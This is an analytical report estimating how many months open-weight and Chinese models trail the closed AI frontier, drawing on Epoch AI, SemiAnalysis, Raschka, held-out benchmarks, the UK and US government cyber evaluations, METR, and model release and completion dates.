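The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Because the capability scores are uncertain, Epoch AI refits the index many times, each time on a random sample of its benchmark results drawn with replacement. If an open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. For each day of the study, it finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model on the study day, and counts the days between the two dates.

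Under this rule, a model can score lower in 94% of the reruns and still count as having caught up. The October study used a similar test and counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having matched GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

The lenient rule makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the data rule out a tie, but it makes the gap look shorter when scores are noisier. A new model's score is uncertain because few people have tested it, so it is harder to show that the model is significantly worse than an older one. Six months also fits better with the index's rate of progress. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by eight points.

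Even six months may underestimate the gap. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and points out that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The lag is similar or longer on some more specialised tests. The UK's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

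Epoch AI has also found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The average lag is longer than that of open-weight models over a similar period, probably because Western companies such as Meta released some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024.

### How long each model stayed at the top

In a study published in July 2026, Epoch AI used the index to measure how long each leading model kept its place. It found that GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next longest leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini, 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 61 for GPT-5. Seventeen models led the index between GPT-4 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

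A company can keep its lead for longer than the seven weeks that a single model now does, because the same company often releases the next leading model. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, for example, so OpenAI led for 194 days in all before Google passed it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In a later table of scores from Epoch AI, the lead changes 16 times between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In eight of those changes, one OpenAI model replaces another. As a company, OpenAI led for about seven months, from 16 April to 18 November 2025, and again for about six months, from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026.

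These runs are somewhat fragile, because even a small increase in score counts as a change of leader. Epoch AI also recalculates every score when it adds new data. In the scores it published with the May 2026 study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which would have interrupted the second run for two weeks.

A company can also stay at the top for longer than rivals need to reach its earlier level. OpenAI released o3, which scores 147.06 in the later table, on 16 April 2025. No rival equalled that score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro seven months later. But xAI's Grok 4 had scored 146.91 in July, less than three months after o3 came out. The 0.15-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so either interval is defensible.

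### SemiAnalysis's three eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using a single continuous scale, because developers design each benchmark to separate the models of its time and stop caring about it once models do well. They instead divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open-weight developers took in each era to match the first important closed model. They find that this time halves from one era to the next.

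The four benchmarks for the early-scaling era cover school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. The reasoning era's tests include the AIME competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very specialised questions. The agentic era's tests cover longer tasks such as software engineering and online research. Cloutier and colleagues scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the era's best result was 100, then took a simple average across benchmarks. They ran most of the tests themselves, with settings close to those used when each model came out.

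The three intervals can be reconstructed from the release dates. Below, the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo starts on the date Epoch AI gives, which is also the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

| Era | First closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Revised DeepSeek-R1, 28 May 2025 | 8.5 months |
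| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The pattern holds under some changes. Starting the first era with GPT-4 instead, and keeping Llama 3.1 405B as the match, gives intervals of 16, 8.5 and 4.8 months, which are even closer to halving each time.

Other choices of first model reduce or eliminate the shortening between the last two eras. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Claude Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use than GPT-5.2, which came out 17 days later and did better on the study's own tests. They also report that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six months. Starting the era with GPT-5.2 would make the fall from the reasoning era less than a third. The reasoning era is just as sensitive to the choice of its first model. The interval from the release of full o1 in December 2024 to the revised R1 is 5.7 months,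 so starting the two eras with full o1 and GPT-5.2 would show no shortening.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. In Epoch AI's later table, Llama 2-70B scored 113.6 on the ECI and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113.0. Meta released Llama 2-70B in July 2023, so the first interval falls from 20 months to less than eight. Both scores are uncertain by several points, but on SemiAnalysis's tests GPT-3.5 Turbo was far ahead, with 75.7 to Llama 2-70B's 39.9. The original DeepSeek-R1 had also passed o1-preview on the ECI by January 2025.

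With the same three starting models, the intervals on the ECI are therefore 7.6 months, 4.3 months and at most 4.8 months. They are shorter after the first era but do not keep halving.

Even a real fall in these intervals could be due to more frequent releases. Cloutier and colleagues report that the leading companies released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. A company that releases models more often makes a smaller improvement each time, which takes less time to match. The interval for each model could then shrink while the follower stayed just as far behind.

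### Raschka's count in days

A simpler comparison by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka shows no steady fall in the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates each open-weight model's backward-looking gap on the day its weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Raschka chose it over the company's better-known Intelligence Index because each version of that index uses different tests, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

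| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with the case history, in which R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. The 71-day figure for Llama is more surprising. Counting back from Llama's release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, but by the developers' published scores, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3, 7.5 months after the announcement. Cloutier and colleagues also name DeepSeek-V3 as the match, with a score of 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. ECI scores are consistent with Raschka's result, but only narrowly, at 129.0 for Llama and 128.8 for GPT-4o. Open-weight developers therefore took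 either about two months or about seven to match GPT-4o, depending on the tests.

Amazon's figure of 175 days measures only Amazon's lag. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed that level when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Open-weight developers as a group therefore needed at most 148 days to match Fable 5. Without Ergo, the intervals are 71, 130, 95 and 64 days. The latest is the shortest, but only a week shorter than the 2024 interval.

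A follower's lag also tends to be smallest at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no open-weight developer had released a better model in the meantime. Anthropic had released one, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index on 3 December, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

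### Kimi K3 on different scales

Several analysts measured Kimi K3 within weeks of its announcement on 16 July 2026, and their estimates of the gap varied with the scale they used. Most of the figures below come from scaling01, who compared Chinese models with American ones. Kimi K3 was both the leading Chinese model and the leading open-weight model, so this comparison is nearly the same as one between open-weight and closed models.

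| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's tests for the agentic era | 1.2 at most |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, counted from the release of the weights | 3.1 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |

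Kimi K3 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's tests than Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older, but Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work. They say this is partly because Anthropic's products are better, but largely because developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on close imitations of the tasks.

Part of the difference between the indexes comes from what they contain. The people who run the Intelligence Index choose its weights by hand, and by scaling01's count 58% of the weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems. The index also ignores how difficult each benchmark is. Kimi K3 was at its best on agent tasks and programming. It was at the frontier in writing fast code for graphics chips, for example, but on FrontierMath's very hard mathematics problems it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01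 treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability. If that is right, both figures can be correct. A business that wants cheap help with programming might consider Kimi K3 about six weeks behind, while the longer figure is the better measure of how far Chinese AI research lags in general.

Moonshot's own comparison was even more favourable to Kimi K3. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or serious mathematics.

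The ECI figure has held up so far, though it is less precise than it looks. scaling01 calculated a provisional score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the few results available in July, and Epoch AI later gave the model 157.3. Both scores fall between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the gap is still 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that interval, the first American model to score as high would be GPT-5.2 Pro, 7.1 months earlier, and at the top it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, 2.8 months earlier. The uncertainty about this one model is larger than the difference between Epoch AI's averages for 2023–2025 and 2026.

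None of these figures includes the distance to Claude Mythos Preview. The 11 months that scaling01 forecast for a Chinese match follow the trend for all Chinese models, and the trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone give earlier dates:

| Trend | Forecast date of a match | Months after Mythos Preview | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
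| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |

The ranges cover only the uncertainty in fitting each line. They don't account for progress speeding up or slowing down, or for error in Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161, which scaling01 puts between 158 and 166. At Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, a three-point error in that score would move the forecast by more than two and a half months.

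Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are an early sign that the forecasts may be slightly too long. scaling01 put Claude Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index less than seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. A similar result on the ECI would mean that Moonshot had matched Mythos Preview just before the start of its forecast range. However, Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on the ECI, and the same may well be true of K3.1 Pro.

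## Measurements on held-out tests and by government evaluators

Many of the benchmarks behind these estimates are public, so developers can train their models on the questions or on close imitations of them. A held-out test makes this harder because its owner keeps the tasks from developers. On held-out tests, and in tests by the British and American governments, open-weight models have mostly been four to ten months behind the frontier, compared with estimates of one to six months from other scales.

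### How benchmark tasks get into training

A public benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, and people copy them into papers, forum posts and code repositories. Developers collect training text from the web, so a model may have been trained on the test questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can recall answers it could not have worked out, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new questions of the same kind.

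Developers usually try to remove test questions by searching the training text for matching runs of words, as DeepSeek did for R1, but this misses translated or reworded questions. Even a little exposure can make a score jump, as it did for Gemini Ultra on HellaSwag.

A developer can also raise its model's score without using any of the benchmark's own tasks. Reasoning models learn from practice environments, which combine a task with a program that checks the result. Suppose a benchmark asks models to fix faults in 12 well-known software projects. A developer can collect thousands of fixed faults from similar projects, undo the fixes, and use each project's own tests to check the model's repairs. The model gets better at repairing software in general, but it improves most at the kind of repair the benchmark contains. Keeping the benchmark secret only partly prevents this, since a developer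 who knows roughly what the tasks are like can still imitate them.

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), says that the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new versions of these environments, and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese laboratories to keep up on any popular benchmark that an environment can mirror. Open-weight models are very far behind on some less familiar tests, such as the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the unusual machine-learning problems of WeirdML. But Lambert thinks it would be naive to attribute the models' success to benchmark training alone, because they also do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests.

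### Nine public and eight private benchmarks

A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks measured how much the choice of test matters. Nine were public, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The other eight, including WeirdML, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, were wholly or mostly private. The researchers, who run WeirdML, took almost all the scores from Epoch AI's collection.

The comparison uses a series of thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, according to the developers' published scores, o1-preview was the first closed model to pass 70% on GPQA Diamond, with 73.3% on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to do so, with 71.5% on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

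The researchers would date this gap to January 2025, when it closed. Gaps that are still open are therefore missing from the figures for every period, so the researchers can compare recent gaps fairly with older ones. They left out a threshold if the benchmark's owner had not tested a model that would probably have changed the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to include more data. They had about 110 data points in the end.

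Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so a quirk of one or two tests is unlikely to explain the growth.

These figures are longer than the backward-looking gap of the best open-weight model would be, because a new model often crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models may have crossed the lower ones long before. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, later scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 in an American government test. One of the researchers agreed that such a score would count as a gap of about five months at the levels closed models first reached in November 2025, and of eight or nine months at lower levels. The average would therefore be higher than the model's own gap of about five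 months.

The data also have several weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge:

- Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers. On GSM8K about 70% do, and the developers did not all give their models the same number of solved examples.
- Owners of private tests often run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. A faulty set-up there can lower a model's score, and the fault can be hard to notice.
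- Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones. Scores vary by chance, so the first model to pass a threshold has often been a little lucky, and closed developers get more chances to be lucky.
- Closed laboratories partly saw some of the private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI means sending the tasks to their developers' servers.

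The last three tend to exaggerate the gap, especially on private tests, so 8 to 10 months may be an overestimate. Secrecy also may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests were private, and open-weight models may be worse at reasoning. The researchers speculate that the gap in real work is even larger, because the big closed laboratories have more varied data and learn more from paying customers.

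### The UK institute's cybersecurity tests

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two open-weight models that seemed most likely to lead in cybersecurity when they came out.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technically minded beginner, and eight would typically need someone with more than ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

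Both did worse on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cybersecurity even when released. On this test, AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 but understates DeepSeek's lag.

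AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The step count also does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it could not keep a long plan going. Still, the longer gap on longer tasks fits the view that open-weight models are closest to the frontier where practice tasks are easiest to build.

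AISI did little to adapt its set-up to the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its comparison also gives every model the same number of tokens, although the open-weight models cost much less. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though this would help only if some of those attempts got further than average.

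In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The new figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that the gap narrowed, but AISI has not published the earlier results in detail, so outsiders cannot check how similar the tests were. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had also used other organisations' data to estimate that the general gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, to between 4 and 8 months.

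The recent narrowing could be temporary. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026, which predate the large jump in cyber ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers will match that jump as quickly.

### GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index

Z.ai claimed to have done so with its next model, GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses the company's former name, reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, the attack-building test. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview with its own version of that test. If the two versions are comparable, GLM-5.3 was within three points of Mythos Preview about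 four months after Mythos Preview was announced.

Two high scores are weak evidence for a general claim, particularly when the developer chose which results to emphasise. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored lower than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI covers a broader set of tests, about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an attack. It combines their results using a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's general index. In October 2026, Barry and his colleague Jaeho Lee reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this scale and scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. That puts it at about the level of February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview.

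AISI had already placed the previous model, GLM-5.2, at the February level on its short tasks. Yet GLM-5.3 seems to be much better at building attacks, scoring more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The two organisations' scales are therefore not comparable, and the change from four months in July to six or seven in October does not show that the gap widened.

Other outside tests of GLM-5.3 support the ranking more than the estimated lag in months. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leaders. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight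 model in cybersecurity.

A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users.

### How CAISI calculates a lag

CAISI's reports are the most detailed government comparisons of Chinese and American models across several subjects. CAISI uses the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies it to each task instead of to a model's total score on each benchmark. It also fixes the slope at 1, so that no task separates models more sharply than another. It weights each subject equally, so that a subject with many benchmarks doesn't dominate the result. It then scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

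In May 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

V4 Pro looked much stronger on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, where it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two that it described as held-out and uncontaminated. These were a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, a test built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

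In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. The table shows some of the scores behind the two assessments.

| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | No | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Restricted | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
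| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% (estimated) | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |

GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by four points on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, and by 18 points on PortBench, a software test that is not public. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on standard coding benchmarks.

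Contamination is a plausible explanation, but the table does not prove it. Every model gets nearly full marks in mathematics, so that test could not show a large gap in ability. DeepSeek's model was also well behind on the hacking puzzles, which are public. PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles all leave plenty of room for the best models to score above the open-weight ones, so some of the gap may reflect harder or less familiar tasks rather than the secrecy of the test questions.

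The six-month lag for GLM-5.2 is also not strictly comparable with the eight-month lag for DeepSeek, because the July assessment left out abstract reasoning. In May, that was one of five equally weighted subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of it among the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so dropping the test could have shortened the measured lag even if GLM-5.2 was no better than DeepSeek's model.

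In cybersecurity alone, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, about four months behind, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

### Criticisms of CAISI's figures

CAISI avoided one fault of the 17-benchmark study by downloading the open-weight models and running them on its own servers. It checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. Such scores can be sensitive to the prompt, and GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

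CAISI's limits on computing are more open to dispute. It gave each model the same token budget and the same simple agent program, but a company using an open-weight model could spend more tokens for the same money or build a program that suits the model better. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, counting only the tasks that both models solved.

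CAISI also has an institutional interest in the result. Its parent, the standards agency NIST, says CAISI supports efforts to secure American leadership in AI. Choosing the benchmarks in advance leaves less room for bias, and the British institute's agreement on GLM-5.2 is reassuring, though the two institutes work together.

Outsiders have sometimes waited months for the results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do with them. The official called American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out much faster, a week after the model's announcement.

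UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so small differences between reports mean little. The institutes did not convert the result into a lag in months, and they tested only cybersecurity.

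### METR's time horizons

METR keeps many of the tasks behind its time horizons private. As of spring 2026, the last Chinese model it had tested was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Kimi's time horizon at a 50% success rate was just under an hour, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about eight months earlier, in February 2025. At an 80% success rate, Kimi's horizon was about 15 minutes.

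CAISI tested the same model and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. METR's result is therefore a fair measure of the best Chinese models that autumn, though METR ran the model through an outside hosting company. METR has since changed its method, and one old result cannot show whether newer models such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 are closer to the leading American ones.

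Another 2026 study applied the same idea to hacking, with ten security professionals helping to estimate how long the tasks take. It estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, within the range AISI later found for GLM-5.2.

### Disagreement about the direction

| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 8 |
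| Eight mostly private benchmarks | Best models, spring 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI, four subjects | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity only | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

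All these estimates are longer than the two months that DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested for V4 Pro. The lag also varied by subject. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability, at least on short tasks.

The 17-benchmark study found that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier had grown since January 2025, while AISI found that it had narrowed since the first nine months of that year. Both could be right. R1 had brought open-weight models close to the frontier in mathematics and science questions, which many benchmarks of the time tested, so the study's trend starts from an unusually small gap. AISI measured hacking, where open-weight models were still 6 to 10 months behind in 2025, so the gap had more room to narrow.

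The study and AISI's analysis also cover different periods. The study appeared before GLM-5.2, the model for which AISI found the shortest lag, and AISI's analysis ends before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six, which might have helped to decide between the two if CAISI had tested the same subjects both times.

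## Internal completion dates and unreleased models

Release dates do not show how long each developer had a finished model before the public did. With "delay" meaning the time between completing a model and releasing it,

interval between completions = interval between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Leading developers sometimes mention in safety documents how long they waited between finishing a model and announcing it, but followers rarely disclose their own delays. Correcting only the leader's date exaggerates the lag. Cottier's dates put the announcements of GPT-3 and Gopher 18.5 months apart. Correcting only OpenAI's date raises the interval to 26 months, but correcting both lowers it to 14, because DeepMind held its model back for longer.

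### GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than three months before the company launched ChatGPT. Cloutier and colleagues put the time from the end of training to release at 218 days (7.2 months), which would mean training ended on 8 August.

Seven months before release, OpenAI did not yet have the version of GPT-4 it would sell. It first made an early version that could follow instructions, then trained the launch version further to be helpful and avoid harm. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, had access only to earlier versions. The launch version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on it on 10 March 2023, four days before release. The delay between completion and release was therefore anything from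 four days to seven months, depending on how finished a model has to be to count as complete.

August is probably the better date for when OpenAI had most of GPT-4's ability. Fortune reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI attributed part of the model's greater accuracy to its size and the amount of data in its initial training.

OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launching GPT-4, partly because it worried that the model would set off a race. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk. If they were right, delaying a release also lengthens the developer's lead, because rivals start responding later.

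Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 12 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and 19 months after OpenAI finished training it. The gap between the models' completion dates is 19 months only if Anthropic released Opus as soon as it was ready, and 12 months if Anthropic held Opus back as long as OpenAI held GPT-4. Google's dates limit OpenAI's lead to at most 16 months, because Google announced scores for Gemini Ultra, a rough equal of GPT-4, in early December 2023.

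### OpenAI's reasoning research before o1

OpenAI's o1 has no single completion date, as it came out of years of research, some of it unsuccessful. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* traces it partly to MathGen, a team that was teaching OpenAI's models to solve school competition problems in 2022. In one early reasoning method that OpenAI published, described in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project*, a model wrote 100 answers to each problem and a second model picked the best one. OpenAI published an update in May 2023, so rivals knew about this part of the research.

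The method behind o1 seems to have started working that autumn. A machine-written summary on TubeGraph of an interview with Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, dates the change to around October 2023, when a model that the researchers let think for longer began solving problems the way o1 later did. Hunter Lightman of MathGen described what sounds like the same moment in Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, without giving a date. He said a model trained with the new method had beaten all the team's specialised systems on mathematics tests, and that when it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back a step.

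The public first heard of this work in November 2023, after OpenAI's board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged in an internal email a project called Q*, which could reportedly do very well on basic mathematics tests.

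These reports are poor evidence of how capable Q* was. Reuters could not obtain the letter, and its sources described it as one of several grievances behind Altman's removal. Former board member Helen Toner testified at a 2026 trial that the removal had no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). The project was real, though, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* confirms that the approach, called Q-Star and also Strawberry, eventually became o1.

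OpenAI was still developing o1 for at least part of the roughly 11 months between October 2023 and the release of o1-preview. After the advances of 2023, it set up a team under Daniel Selsam to develop the approach, and TechCrunch reports that building o1 took a large share of staff and GPUs. Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning at OpenAI, recalled that progress was smooth inside the company even though outsiders saw leaps, according to Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*.

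DeepSeek matched o1-preview in mathematics on 20 November 2024, about 13 months after OpenAI's researchers first saw the method work. DeepSeek must have seen its own method work before that release, so it was less than 13 months behind in making the discovery. If its first success came after it published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, it was at least four months behind.

The correction for finished models is probably smaller. R1's two main training runs together took less than 12 days, and they started from a base model that DeepSeek released 25 days before R1. Unless DeepSeek began the runs well before releasing the base model, it held the finished R1 for at most two weeks before release. OpenAI has not said when it finished o1-preview, but its lead in finished models was probably about four months or longer.

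Some knowledge of the method behind o1 left OpenAI before the announcement, with little effect. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalled a colleague who moved to a competing laboratory after OpenAI had discovered the approach but before it announced o1. The colleague had not thought the work was very important, and the competitor redirected its research only when it saw o1. This is one anecdote, but it supports measuring rivals' response times from the September 2024 announcement.

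### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model would not damage internal systems. It announced the model 42 days later. Its published scores come from the final version unless stated otherwise, so outsiders cannot tell whether the February version was as good.

The public got a similarly capable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos Preview was completed in mid-February and count 114 days from then to Fable 5's release. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as a configuration of a new model, so the 114 days roughly measure how long the public waited for that level of ability, not a delay in releasing a single finished model.

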